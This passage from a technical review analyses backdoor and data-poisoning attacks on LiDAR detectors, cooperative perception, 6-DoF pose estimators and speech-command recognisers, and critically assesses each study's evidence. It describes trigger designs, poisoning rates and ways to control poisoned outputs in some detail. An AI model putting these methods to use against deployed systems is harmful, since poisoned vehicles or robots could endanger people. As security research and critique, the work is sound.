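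The comparison with a random ball does not distinguish between these explanations, because an optimised pattern would also do better than a random one as an ordinary adversarial example. Parsons and Li omit a test on an unpoisoned detector. They also do not report how many of the 200 pedestrians and cyclists the poisoned detector found before they added the trigger, so some of the objects that seemed to disappear may be ones it would have missed anyway.

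In wider tests, they trained PointPillars with 360 combinations of poisoning rate, ball radius and point density. With most combinations, the trigger disrupted the detection of more than 80% of objects, and this share varied little with the poisoning rate. Disappearances without a false car were most common with small balls and low poisoning rates, the settings that exposed the detector to the least of the trigger during training. A learned rule should weaken under those conditions, so most of the disappearances probably have another cause, though this evidence is indirect.

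The false cars look more like a backdoor, since they became more frequent as the poisoning rate rose, up to a plateau at around 5–10%. But the success rate rose only from 73% to a high of 83% with at least ten times as many poisoned frames, which is consistent with a mixture of learning and ordinary deception in unknown proportions.

A test of the trigger's shape also suggests that point density matters. Parsons and Li compared the ball with a box that had the proportions of a car, and this time the optimisation included information about a car's shape. The box made the detector identify only 26% of objects as cars, compared with 61% for the ball, and disrupted 44% of detections, compared with 97%. If the detector were mainly learning the trigger as part of a car's appearance, a car-shaped trigger might do better than a ball. The box spread the same number of points over a larger volume,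 so fewer fell in each of the detector's cells.

The 61% in this test is lower than the 73%, even though it comes from a detector with 2% of frames poisoned, four times the rate behind the 73%, with the same number of points and apparently the same radius. Parsons and Li did only one training run per setting, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance, but this difference suggests that they vary by 10 points or more. They also chose their main setting from the 360 combinations after seeing the results, and its radius of 1 metre produced the most misclassifications. At the same point density, the median over all radii and poisoning rates was only 33%.

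The simplest way to resolve the question would be to fine-tune PointPillars on clean data for the same number of passes and then test both triggers on it. This would show how often the triggers work without poisoning and how much fine-tuning alone reduces performance on clean data.

### Would a real object produce these points?

All of the tests add points to stored scans, and these points do not behave like laser returns. The trigger has 1,000 points at every distance, whereas a solid ball with a 1-metre radius would return that many at about 11 metres, around 320 at 20 metres and 80 at 40 metres, assuming the beam spacing used in the previous section. A pedestrian at 20 metres returns about 100 points, a tenth as many as the trigger.

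The position of the points is also unrealistic. Parsons and Li centre the trigger on the object and rest it on the ground. A ball of that size encloses a whole pedestrian, and on a car most of it lies inside the bodywork, where a real scanner would record almost nothing. The attack's most realistic version depends on a data-collection vehicle recording the poisoned objects, but no such vehicle could have recorded the poisoned cars used to train the detector.

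Parsons and Li argue that a physical trigger is feasible, but the object they illustrate is much smaller than the one they tested. The illustrated object is 0.4 metres across with 30 reflecting elements, and they present it as a trigger for disappearance. In their tests, balls with a radius of up to 0.9 metres seldom produced false cars. They also argue, without experiments, that existing defences would fail against Mirage.

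### An attacker inside a network of vehicles

*BadMDA* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the labels correct, but its attacker needs far more access. It targets cooperative perception, in which vehicles share what their sensors detect so that each can perceive objects hidden from its own position. Each vehicle computes a grid of features from its scan and sends it to the others. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, writes the receiving vehicle's output as

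$$\hat y = h\big(\text{fuse}(f_{\text{ego}},\{\Phi(f_k)\}_{k\neq\text{ego}})\big)$$

where $f_{\text{ego}}$ is the vehicle's own feature grid, $f_k$ is the grid from vehicle $k$, $\Phi$ translates foreign features into a common form, and $h$ produces the boxes.

Features need translating between vehicles because the vehicles do not all run the same detector. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (2022) points out that models differ between companies, and even between one company's software versions, so one vehicle's features may be of little use to another vehicle's model. Domain adaptation is the training that closes this gap. According to Parsons and Li, BadMDA's attacker joins as one of the vehicles and shares crafted feature maps during this training, which plants a backdoor that makes the detector miss objects. A reviewer who checked only the scans and boxes would find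 nothing to correct, because the poison is in the features.

A similar weakness exists outside driving. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (2024) describes users who adapt a trained model to new, unlabeled data, some of it from a malicious provider. The provider can plant a backdoor through the inputs alone, and a reviewer has no labels to check.

Parsons and Li object that BadMDA requires white-box access to parts of the victim's model, which they consider unrealistic for mainstream self-driving systems. Research on cooperative perception often assumes this access. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) and *CP-Guard+* (2025), two defences against malicious participants, both justify it on the grounds that a participating attacker has the shared model installed and can read its parameters. This reasoning is weakest in the setting that BadMDA attacks, because vehicles that all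 ran the same model would have much less need for domain adaptation. If their models differ, owning one vehicle doesn't give an attacker the weights of another.

These two defences also address attacks that happen at a different time, while the system is in use. The malicious vehicle alters its features, and in *CP-Guard+* it computes a new perturbation for every frame. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* studies perturbations computed in advance, including a case where the attacker knows nothing about the victim's software. Both kinds of attack end when the receiving vehicle stops accepting the altered features. BadMDA changes the receiving model, so excluding the malicious vehicle after adaptation would not remove the backdoor.

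## How can a backdoor control an estimated pose?

A backdoor in a 6-DoF pose estimator changes an object's reported position and rotation, whereas one in a LiDAR detector can make it miss an object, report one that isn't there or draw the wrong box. In 6DAttack (AAAI proceedings, March 2026), Guo and colleagues plant a backdoor that adds a fixed offset to the estimated pose whenever a trigger object is in view. How they build the offset into the model depends on how the model computes a pose.

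### Two ways to estimate a pose

A pose consists of a rotation matrix $R$ and a translation vector $t$. Together they convert a point $P$ on the object's 3D model into the camera's coordinates, and the camera then projects it to a pixel $(u, v)$:

$$Z_c \begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = K\,(R P + t)$$

The matrix $K$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre, and $Z_c$ is the point's depth along the viewing direction. If the focal length is 600 pixels, for example, an object 1 metre away that slides 10 cm sideways moves 600 × 0.1 / 1 = 60 pixels in the image.

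Keypoint methods work through this equation backwards. Their geometric solver looks for the $R$ and $t$ that project the object's known points closest to the pixels where the network found them, a task called the Perspective-n-Point (PnP) problem. The hard part is finding the keypoints in the image, especially if something hides them. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *PVNet*, let the pixels vote. Each pixel $p$ on the object predicts a unit vector towards each keypoint $x_k$:

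$$v_k(p) = \frac{x_k - p}{\lVert x_k - p \rVert_2}$$

PVNet picks two pixels at random and takes the point where their lines cross as a candidate position for the keypoint. Every other pixel on the object votes for that candidate if its own vector points to within about 8° of it. PVNet repeats this many times, averages the candidates weighted by their votes, and passes their spread to the PnP solver as a measure of each keypoint's uncertainty. A few pixels with wrong directions have little influence on the result.

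The alternative is to train a network to output the pose itself. *DenseFusion* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) takes a colour image and a depth map, and combines colour and shape features at each pixel of the object. From each pixel's features, the network predicts a complete pose and a confidence score. The system keeps the pose with the highest score, and a second network then corrects it in two rounds.

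Guo and colleagues also attack *PoseDiffusion* (Wang, Rupprecht and Novotny, 2023), a less obvious choice because it estimates the poses of cameras, rather than objects, from several photographs of one scene. It starts from random poses and removes the noise step by step, guided by the images. For an object that stands still, the camera's pose relative to the object contains the same information as the object's pose relative to the camera. Guo and colleagues describe PoseDiffusion as taking colour and depth images, but it uses only colour, and they do not explain how they adapted it.

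### When does a pose count as correct?

The most common measure is the average distance of model points (ADD). It places the object's 3D model in the estimated pose $(\hat R, \hat t)$ and in the true pose, and averages the distance between corresponding points:

$$\text{ADD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in \mathcal P} \big\lVert (\hat R x + \hat t) - (R x + t) \big\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of $m$ model points. A pose counts as correct if ADD is below a tenth of the object's diameter, so the limit for a 20 cm object is 2 cm. For symmetric objects, such as a plain bowl, researchers often measure the distance to the closest point instead, since several rotations look the same.

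Guo and colleagues use two further tests. The first requires the position to be within 5 cm of the truth and the rotation within 5°. The second requires the model points to be within 5 pixels, on average, of their true positions in the image.

These tests can give different results, especially when the error is in depth. With the camera from the example above, a 20 cm object at 1 metre is 120 pixels wide. If the estimator puts it at 1.03 metres, ADD is 3 cm and the pose fails. But the object's outline shrinks by only about 3.5 pixels, so the pose easily passes the image test. An estimator that uses only colour, like PVNet, is prone to this type of error, while DenseFusion has a depth map to correct it.

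### How the offset gets into the model

To poison a training sample, Guo and colleagues render a 3D object into the colour image as the trigger. Some of these objects are artificial models (a mouse and a Rubik's cube), and others are everyday objects from the pose datasets (a banana and a toy). For estimators that use depth, they also change the depth map so that the trigger appears in both inputs. Then they shift the pose label of the target object, which is a different object in the same scene. One simple way to write such a shift is

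$$R^* = R_\Delta R, \qquad t^* = t + \Delta$$

with the same rotation $R_\Delta$ and translation $\Delta$ in every poisoned sample. The false pose is relative to the true one, so it follows the object around.

DenseFusion's training loss is essentially the ADD between the predicted and labelled poses, weighted by confidence. The false label on a poisoned sample is the attacker's pose, so each such sample trains the model to reduce the ADD between its prediction and that pose. ADD is also the main measure that Guo and colleagues use to score the attack.

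PVNet's training targets are the unit vectors, which are computed from the keypoints' projections in the image, and its loss doesn't include the pose. The attacker therefore has to displace the projected keypoints. This changes the target direction for every pixel on the object, and the PnP solver then converts the displaced keypoints into a false pose. Guo and colleagues stress that the offset must be "fixed and ordered", because the displaced keypoints have to fit a single false pose.

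They don't specify whether they shift the pose before the projection or the keypoints afterwards, and the two give different results. When an object slides 10 cm sideways, its nearer parts move further in the image than its distant parts (67 pixels at a depth of 0.9 metres, 55 pixels at 1.1 metres). If an attacker instead shifts all keypoints by 60 pixels, the best-fitting pose is roughly that of an object that has swung around the camera, moving 10 cm to the side and turning by about 6°. Guo and colleagues list as a limitation that their simple offset deforms the projection.

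The offset must also be the same in every poisoned sample. Suppose the same trigger appears in all of them, but half shift the object to the left and half to the right. Nothing in the image indicates which shift to predict, so the network can at best predict a compromise. If the shifts point equally in all directions, they cancel out and the best compromise is the true position, so the attack fails. A classifier's backdoor avoids this problem because its target label is fixed.

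### Results by model and poisoning rate

Guo and colleagues put the trigger in 5% to 20% of the training samples. The attack success rate was 100% in all 26 poisoned runs. The next table shows how often the estimate matched the attacker's chosen pose on scenes with the trigger, and how often it matched the true pose on scenes without it. An estimate counts as a match if its error is at most a tenth of the object's diameter.

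| Estimator | Object / trigger | Attacker's pose reached, at 5 / 10 / 15 / 20% poisoning | Correct on clean scenes, at 0 / 5 / 10 / 15 / 20% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseFusion | Cracker box / mouse | 56.2 / 92.8 / 97.7 / 96.5% | 100 / 100 / 100 / 99.9 / 97.6% |
| DenseFusion | Pitcher / banana | 66.2 / 91.9 / 95.4 / 91.3% | 99.9 / 99.9 / 100 / 99.9 / 97.2% |
| PoseDiffusion | Apple / Rubik's cube | 70.8 / 70.9 / 71.3 / 72.8% | 71.8 / 71.3 / 72.5 / 71.5 / 71.3% |
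| PVNet | Can / mouse | 8.4 / 12.1 / 15.5 / 18.0% | 54.4 / 54.0 / 41.8 / 18.0 / 28.9% |
| PVNet | Cat / mouse | 3.7 / 7.1 / 9.2 / 10.5% | 38.1 / 30.1 / 38.9 / 36.8 / 24.7% |
| PVNet | Cat / toy | 20.8 / 36.1 / – / –% | 38.1 / 56.5 / 54.0 / – / –% |
| PVNet | Cracker box / Rubik's cube | 29.8 / 32.3 / 34.3 / 37.5% | 53.9 / 53.3 / 47.9 / 46.6 / 42.1% |

With DenseFusion, a 5% poisoning rate gave the attacker moderate control over the estimated pose, and a 10% rate gave nearly full control. With PoseDiffusion, the poisoning rate made no difference, and the model estimated the attacker's pose on scenes with the trigger about as often as it estimated the true pose on clean scenes. PVNet always estimated a wrong pose when the trigger appeared, but seldom the one the attacker wanted.

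Guo and colleagues attribute the weak control over PVNet to the model's accuracy, since an estimator that locates objects imprecisely will also be imprecise when placing them at a false pose. That seems right, but their PVNet was much less accurate than the one Peng and colleagues reported. Without any poisoning, it was correct on 54.4% of scenes with the can and 38.1% of scenes with the cat, compared with 95.5% and 79.3% for Peng and colleagues. Guo and colleagues shrank the images to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes keypoints harder to locate, and they do not mention the 20,000 synthetic images per object that Peng and colleagues added to the training set. The weak control may therefore be a result of this training setup, and a properly trained PVNet might give the attacker much more control.

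Even on DenseFusion, the 97.7% figure comes from the ADD test, the most lenient of the three. In the same run, only 53.7% of triggered estimates were within 5 cm and 5° of the attacker's pose. For an object of this size, an estimate that passes the ADD test is almost certainly within 5 cm, so nearly half of the estimates must have missed the attacker's rotation by more than 5°.

For PVNet the image test is the most lenient. With 20% poisoning, 67.4% of triggered estimates for the can landed within 5 pixels of the attacker's pose, compared with 18.0% by ADD. This is what one would expect from a colour-only estimator that gets the direction right and the depth wrong. (The paper's text has it the other way round and describes ADD as the measure on which PVNet does best, which its own results contradict.)

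### What the attack costs on clean scenes

The paper's abstract calls the effect on benign data "negligible". That is fair for PoseDiffusion, and for DenseFusion if ADD is the only measure. But with 20% poisoning, the share of clean cracker-box scenes that passed the image test fell from 100% to 78.7%, and the share within 5 cm and 5° fell from 100% to 81.4%. A poisoning rate of 10% looks like a better trade-off for the attacker, since both shares stayed above 91% and the estimates still reached the attacker's pose 92.8% of the time.

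Poisoning can greatly reduce PVNet's accuracy. With 15% poisoning, accuracy on the can dropped from 54.4% to 18.0%, which any user who tested the model would notice. Guo and colleagues emphasise the image test instead. They say the loss on that test always stays within 12%, but it was larger in one of their own runs. With the toy as trigger and 5% poisoning, the share of clean scenes that passed fell from 97.0% to 83.7%.

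In that same run, accuracy by ADD rose from 38.1% to 56.5%. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the model by 18 points, and 15% poisoning is unlikely to have hurt accuracy on the can more than 20% did. Results seem to vary a lot between training runs, and the paper reports one value per setting with no estimate of this variation. Chance may therefore explain some of the drops in accuracy, as well as some of the cases where accuracy didn't drop.

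### Why 100% success can mean 3.7% control

The two figures measure different things. The success rate counts estimates whose ADD, position, rotation and image errors all exceed their limits. All four errors are measured against the true pose, so the success rate doesn't measure how close an estimate is to the attacker's pose.

Take the 20 cm object at 1 metre again, and suppose the attacker wants it to appear 10 cm further right and turned by 10° about its centre. Four possible estimates show how the counts diverge:

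| Estimate, relative to the true pose | ADD | Rotation error | Successful attack? | Within 2 cm of the attacker's pose, by ADD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm right, turned 10° | at least 10 cm | 10° | Yes | Yes |
| 10 cm left, turned 10° | at least 10 cm | 10° | Yes | No |
| 10 cm right, not turned | 10 cm | 0° | No | Yes |
| 4 cm right, turned 30° | at least 4 cm | 30° | No | No |

The second estimate is 20 cm from where the attacker wanted the object and still counts as a full success. The third is a pure translation that moves every model point by exactly 10 cm, five times the ADD limit. Its image error is about 60 pixels, but the attack officially fails because the rotation is correct. A robot that acted on this estimate would miss the object by 10 cm. By ADD, the estimate would even count as reaching the attacker's pose, because turning a 20 cm object by 10° moves its points by less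 than the 2 cm limit.

Reporting the distribution of errors relative to both the true pose and the attacker's pose would be more useful. Guo and colleagues list three outcomes in triggered scenes: some estimates moved towards the attacker's pose, some runs failed to produce a valid pose, and some estimates were wrong in unpredictable ways. They don't say how common each was. A random error could be enough for sabotage, but an attacker who wants to move a robot arm to a particular place needs the first outcome.

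The uniform 100% success rate is also surprising. In the weakest run, with the cat, the mouse and 5% poisoning, the poisoned PVNet passed the image test on 97.5% of clean scenes. If the backdoor had failed to activate in even one triggered scene, the estimate there would probably have passed the image test too, bringing the success rate below 100%. So the trigger must have worked every time, even though the model reached the attacker's pose in only 3.7% of cases. This is possible, but an independent reproduction would be useful.

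### Retraining on clean data

Guo and colleagues tested one defence, which was to retrain a poisoned model on clean data. The model had been trained on LINEMOD, a dataset of household objects, with 5% poisoning, and they varied the amount of clean data relative to the original training set. After retraining, the estimates in triggered scenes moved away from the attacker's pose, but not back to the true one. A consistent error remained in a different direction, and the attack's success rate did not fall.

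A likely reason is that clean scenes don't contain the trigger. The loss on clean data is the same whatever the model does when the trigger appears, so nothing pushes the triggered estimate towards the right answer. The weights still change during retraining, and the response to the trigger drifts with them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* when they fine-tuned a backdoored policy for a real robot arm.

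The test has two weaknesses. First, all the published LINEMOD results are for PVNet, whose poisoned versions reached the attacker's pose in at most 21% of triggered scenes at this poisoning rate, so the attacker had little control for retraining to remove. Second, the success rate is a poor measure of recovery. It would remain 100% if retraining cut the average error from 12 cm to 6 cm but left the rotation off by more than 5°. Guo and colleagues did not try an obvious alternative, which is to retrain on scenes with various extra objects and correct pose labels, much like the roof-object defence for LiDAR detectors. This would directly teach the model that an extra object does not change the target's pose.

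### What a wrong pose does to a grasp

A robot that knows an object's shape usually plans its grasp relative to the object. Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026), in *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping*, write the gripper's target as a chain of transformations:

$$T_{\text{world}\to\text{gripper}} = T_{\text{world}\to\text{camera}}\; T_{\text{camera}\to\text{object}}\; T_{\text{object}\to\text{gripper}}$$

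The pose estimator supplies the middle term, and nothing later in the chain corrects an error in it. If the estimate is 10 cm too far right, the gripper will be too. A rotation error adds to this when the grasp point is away from the object's centre. For a handle 10 cm from the centre, a 10° error moves the target by another 1.7 cm.

Grippers tolerate much less than that. In the robot experiments of *Deep Object Pose Estimation for Semantic Robotic Grasping of Household Objects* (2018), the fingers had only 4 cm of travel, so the estimate could be off by at most 2 cm on either side. Wang and colleagues also use 2 cm as the limit for most grippers. Their robot succeeded in 73% of 60 real grasps using poses from an unpoisoned DenseFusion.

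Burde and colleagues simulated millions of grasps that would have worked with a perfect pose and recorded what went wrong when the pose was estimated. The fingers closed without touching the object, the object slipped out, or the gripper hit it on the way in. Errors in position predicted failure well, while errors in rotation or in the image predicted it poorly. This is a further argument against a success criterion that requires a rotation error, because such a criterion excludes pure translations, which may be the attacks most likely to ruin a grasp.

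Smaller offsets could also do damage. In *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, Sarowar and Kim (2026) ran FoundationPose, a more recent estimator, on 2,579 LINEMOD test scenes. It passed the ADD test on 99.7% of them, but simulated grasps planned from its estimates succeeded only 79.1% of the time, compared with 85.6% for grasps planned from the true poses. In scenes where the error was between 5% and 10% of the object's diameter (1 to 2 cm for a 20 cm object), grasps planned from the estimates succeeded 79.6% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the true poses. A backdoor that added such an offset would make some grasps fail while every estimate still passed the ADD test, so its success rate would be zero by Guo and colleagues' definition. Guo and colleagues tested no such attack, and Sarowar and Kim measured only natural errors, so how much harm a deliberate offset would do is unknown.

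### How far the evidence reaches

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated 6DAttack or published another backdoor attack on 6-DoF object pose, although Guo and colleagues have released their code. Their results cover three estimators and five objects. They rendered all the triggers, even the "real object" ones, into existing images and report no trial with a physical object in front of a camera. They split LINEMOD and YCB-Video, a second dataset of household objects, 80:20 into training and test data, but don't say how they chose which frames went where. Both datasets consist of video, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If they split the data by frame, many test scenes had a near-copy in the training set, which would make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. Wang and colleagues put each video in YCB-Video entirely in either the training or the test set, and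 Sarowar and Kim divided LINEMOD into blocks of 50 frames to avoid such near-copies.

The PoseDiffusion results are the hardest to interpret. They come from a single object category, apples. The system also learns from camera poses with an arbitrary scale and rescales the distances in every scene, so a limit of 5 cm has no clear meaning unless someone first recovers the true scale. Guo and colleagues do not describe doing so.

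It is also unclear how well the threat applies to newer estimators. PVNet and DenseFusion train on images of the specific objects they will later locate, so an attacker can backdoor them by poisoning a dataset of those objects. FoundationPose and similar systems can handle objects that were not in their training data, and Sarowar and Kim used FoundationPose's official weights without retraining. To plant a backdoor in such a model, an attacker would have to poison the developers' training data or persuade users to download altered weights.

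Work on related tasks suggests that backdoors can affect other continuous outputs too. *BadDepth* (2025) describes an attack on models that estimate depth from a single camera image. The attack was tested in physical driving scenes, though its trigger is fairly conspicuous. *Invisibility Cloak* (2024) describes an attack on models that locate the joints of a human body in an image. The attacker wants the person to disappear, and the main difficulty is designing a label that does not represent any human pose.

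The closest work on defence is *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which covers models that estimate gaze direction and head pose. Neural Cleanse searches label by label, which is impossible when outputs are continuous, so the researchers adapted existing defences to treat the target output as an unknown vector and search for it by optimisation. This approach would not transfer directly to 6DAttack, because the output under the trigger changes with the object's true pose. A defender would have to search for a constant offset instead of a constant output.

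## Which sounds and voice changes can serve as triggers?

Unlike pose estimation, speech command recognition is plain classification, so an attack succeeds if the model outputs the word the attacker chose. Most research has therefore focused on the trigger. An attacker can add a noise to the clip, change how the whole clip sounds, or have another voice say the word. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide audio triggers in roughly this way in *STEP*, which presents a method for detecting triggered clips.

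### From waveform to word

A recording sampled at 16 kHz contains 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. Most speech-command models first convert these measurements to a spectrogram. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical procedure, which cuts the clip into 25-millisecond windows starting 10 milliseconds apart and sums the energy in each window into 40 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, as in human hearing. A one-second clip becomes a grid with about 98 columns for time and 40 rows for frequency, and a further transform often compresses each column. The network processes the grid much like an image and outputs a probability for each word.

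Most of the experiments below use Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings of words such as "yes", "left" and "stop". In many of the papers, "speech recognition" means identifying which of these words was spoken.

### Ultrasound and the sampling limit

The simplest trigger is a fixed tone $\delta$ added to the waveform $x$, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. People notice an audible tone easily. In *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), 30 volunteers asked to pick out poisoned clips identified 77% of those with a 1 kHz tone. Koffas and colleagues instead used a 21 kHz tone, above the range of human hearing.

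Such a tone reaches the model only if the sampling rate is high enough. Audio sampled at a rate $f_s$ can represent frequencies only up to

$$f_{\max} = \frac{f_s}{2}$$

so 16 kHz audio contains nothing above 8 kHz. A 21 kHz tone completes about 1.3 cycles between two samples, which produces exactly the same numbers as a 5 kHz tone. To prevent this confusion, recorders normally filter out everything above the limit before sampling, and the trigger disappears with it.

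Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, measured the effect with 5% of the training clips poisoned. On Speech Commands at 16 kHz, the 21 kHz tone succeeded on 14.6% of triggered clips with a convolutional network and 2.5% with a recurrent one. On a collection of eating sounds with a higher sampling rate, it succeeded on 99.8%. (Their description of the setup gives the two sampling rates the other way round, but Speech Commands is a 16 kHz collection.)

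Koffas and colleagues avoided the problem by converting all clips from 16 to 44.1 kHz, which raises the limit to 22.05 kHz. In most tests, they added the tone to at most 80 training clips (0.59% of the ten-word set and 0.21% of the thirty-word set) and changed those clips' labels. Longer tones worked better, and success rates came close to 100%. The conversion probably made the trigger unusually easy to learn. Raising the sampling rate adds no sound above 8 kHz, so the range around 21 kHz was nearly empty in every clean clip, and any energy there meant the trigger was present. Clips recorded at 44.1 kHz would contain at least some noise in that range.

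The tone's position mattered only when the tone was short. In the smaller of two convolutional networks, a tone of 20 to 80 milliseconds worked worst in the middle of the clip, where it overlapped the spoken word. Splitting the tone into five pieces spread over the clip worked much better, because the pieces cover more of the grid. A continuous 20-millisecond tone falls within four or five of the 98 columns, while five 4-millisecond pieces together fall within about fifteen.

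According to Chen and colleagues, the attack would fail on most audio systems because they use only frequencies below 8 kHz. Microphone distortion can get around this limit. An ideal microphone's output is proportional to the sound pressure $s$, but a real one also adds a small term proportional to $s^2$. If $s$ contains two tones with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, the squared term contains a tone at the difference, $f_1 - f_2$. Two inaudible tones can therefore produce an audible one inside the microphone, at a frequency the system keeps. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes an attack by Zheng and colleagues that uses ultrasound this way. The trigger is ultrasonic only during the attack. The poisoned training clips contain the sound that the microphone would pick up, which a reviewer might hear. Ultrasonic attacks also need special equipment to produce the sound, according to the survey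 *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023).

Attackers can also use a very quiet trigger at frequencies that ordinary loudspeakers can play. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) reports a trigger with less than half the power of the background noise. It succeeded on more than 98.2% of digital clips and 81.0% in physical tests.

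### Everyday sounds

Xin and colleagues used sounds that people hear but ignore. They added rain, a whistle or a bird call to 5% of the training clips from Speech Commands and changed the labels of those clips. The attack success rate for all three sounds was at least 99.2% with the convolutional network and at least 96.1% with the recurrent one. Rain still succeeded more than 90% of the time when it lasted only 0.1 seconds, and more than 85% when they reduced its amplitude to a tenth.

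In a clean-label version of the attack, with 1,000 poisoned recordings of the target word (again 5% of all clips), the rain trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time on the convolutional network. The poisoning is heavier than 5% suggests, because with ten equally common words, those 1,000 clips make up about half of all recordings of the target word.

A trigger sound such as rain can activate the backdoor without any action by the attacker, but the attacker then can't control when this happens, and rain would activate it for every user. Xin and colleagues note that common sounds activate the backdoor more readily but also make it easier to discover.

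### A sound optimised to work anywhere in the clip

*FlowMur* builds its trigger by optimisation. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FlowMur*, assume an attacker who can alter only recordings of the target word, leaves their labels correct, and knows nothing about the victim's model. The attacker collects recordings of other words, trains a surrogate model on them together with the target word, and solves

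$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x}\sum_{\tau} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(\mathrm{Add}(x,\delta,\tau)+w),\, y_t\big), \qquad |\delta| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{Add}(x,\delta,\tau)$ is the clip $x$ with the trigger $\delta$ starting at time $\tau$, $w$ is random background noise, $y_t$ is the target word, and $\epsilon$ limits the trigger's amplitude. Summing over $\tau$ favours a trigger that works at any position in the clip. In practice, the algorithm picks one random position per clip at each step. The attacker then scales the trigger for each training clip, by default to a thousandth of the clip's energy (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels).

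A half-second trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time on ten words from Speech Commands and 98.3% of the time on a collection of Persian football terms. The poisoning rate was 70% of the target word's recordings, or about 7% of all training clips if the ten words are equally common. Even when only 10% of the target word's recordings were poisoned, the success rate exceeded 80%. As with Mirage, a trigger optimised on an unpoisoned surrogate could fool an unpoisoned victim. But the success rate rose with the poisoning rate, so at least part of the effect comes from the poisoning.

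Lan and colleagues poisoned the same share of recordings with a whistle. The attack succeeded only 36% of the time on Speech Commands when they always placed the whistle at the same position in training, and 57% when they varied the position. Both rates are far below those Xin and colleagues achieved with rain in a clean-label attack. Their rain filled the whole one-second recording, so its position could not vary, whereas the whistle lasted half a second.

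### Pitch, masking and guitar effects

An added sound is the closest audio equivalent of a patch on an image. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) notes that most attacks of this kind imitate those on image classifiers. An attacker can instead transform the whole recording, so that the model receives $S(x)$ rather than $x + \delta$. The trigger then has no separate waveform to cut out, and it sounds different in every clip.

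*Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes two backdoor attacks. The first, pitch boosting and sound masking (PBSM), raises the pitch of the recording by $n$ semitones, which multiplies its frequencies by $2^{n/12}$. The paper uses five semitones, a factor of 1.33, which moves a voice at 200 hertz to 267 hertz. PBSM then inserts a short, high-pitched signal at the loudest part of the clip, where the louder sound makes it harder to hear, an effect called masking. The loudest part comes at a different time in each clip, so the signal's position varies too.

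With 1% of training clips poisoned, PBSM succeeded on 90% to 96% of triggered clips of ten spoken words. Raising the pitch alone succeeded on 73% to 86%. Filtering out PBSM's inserted signal leaves the raised pitch, which still activated the backdoor 65% of the time. Smaller pitch shifts worked poorly on their own. A one-semitone shift succeeded 5% to 38% of the time, depending on the model.

*Going In Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) describes JingleBack, an attack that passes speech through digital guitar effects. In tests of six styles on the 30-word version of Speech Commands, with at most 1% of clips poisoned, its success rate reached 96%. When the poisoned clips kept their correct labels, only two of the six styles worked.

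The effects can damage the speech. Listeners identified the word in 95% of unaltered clips and in 71% to 89% of clips in five of the styles. In the remaining style, which combines a pitch shift, distortion and an echo-like effect called chorus, they identified only 45%. This was one of the two styles that worked with correct labels. Unpoisoned models misclassified about 70% of clips in this style. This means that little of the original word was left to compete with the trigger, but it doesn't explain why a poisoned model gives the attacker's word in particular. The other style that worked with correct labels did less damage. Listeners recognised 86% of its words, and unpoisoned models misclassified 43% to 70% of its clips.

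Researchers continue to find further transformations. *GDBack* (2026) lists triggers based on audio compression, changes in rhythm and small shifts in frequency.

### Another voice, or the same voice in anger

The second attack by Cai and colleagues is voiceprint selection and voice conversion (VSVC). A conversion network gives a recording the timbre of a chosen speaker. Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two people saying the same word at the same pitch. The converted clip sounds like ordinary speech to a listener. The attack's success rate was 92% to 99.6% with ten words and 93% to 98% with thirty, again with 1% of clips poisoned.

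An attacker can plant several backdoors at once by linking a different voice to each of several words. Similar voices would interfere with one another, much like the point-cloud triggers that Shan and colleagues placed close together. VSVC therefore measures how much the candidate voices differ and picks a very different set. With three voices, this raised the average attack success rate from 88–92% for voices picked at random to 93–98%.

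*SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the conversion network with a speech language model, which can imitate a voice or an emotion from a short sample. Software first transcribes the original clip, and the model then turns the text back into speech in the style of the sample, so only the words of the original recording remain. Yao and colleagues used up to five triggers: a male voice, a female voice, and angry, sad and happy speech.

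Each trigger needs its own poisoned clips. With five triggers and ordinary training on Speech Commands, Yao and colleagues needed 1,000 to 1,250 poisoned clips to reach success rates of 96% to 98%. They reduced this to 400 to 500 clips, with success rates above 99.5%, by computing a separate gradient for the normal task and for each backdoor, then weighting the gradients so that no task dominates. This changes the training algorithm, so the attacker must be able to influence the training run, whereas Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who can only poison the data.

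An emotional tone of voice can serve as a trigger without any audio synthesis. *EmoBack* (2024) attacks speaker identification, the task of deciding which of several known people is talking, using recordings already labeled by emotion. The attacker picks an emotion, such as anger, and a target speaker, then relabels some of other people's angry recordings as that speaker. The audio is unchanged, so a reviewer would hear nothing artificial, but the speaker label would be wrong. Sounding angry is then enough to activate the backdoor, so any user might do so by accident. A person's unaltered voice can also serve as the trigger, as in *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

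### The echo of a room

*TrojanRoom*, the attack of Chen and colleagues, uses a change that happens to every recording. Speech reaches a microphone directly and also by way of walls, floor and furniture, and each reflection arrives slightly later and weaker. A function called the room impulse response, $h$, describes this pattern, and the microphone receives approximately

$$x'(t) = \sum_k h(k)\,x(t-k) + n(t)$$

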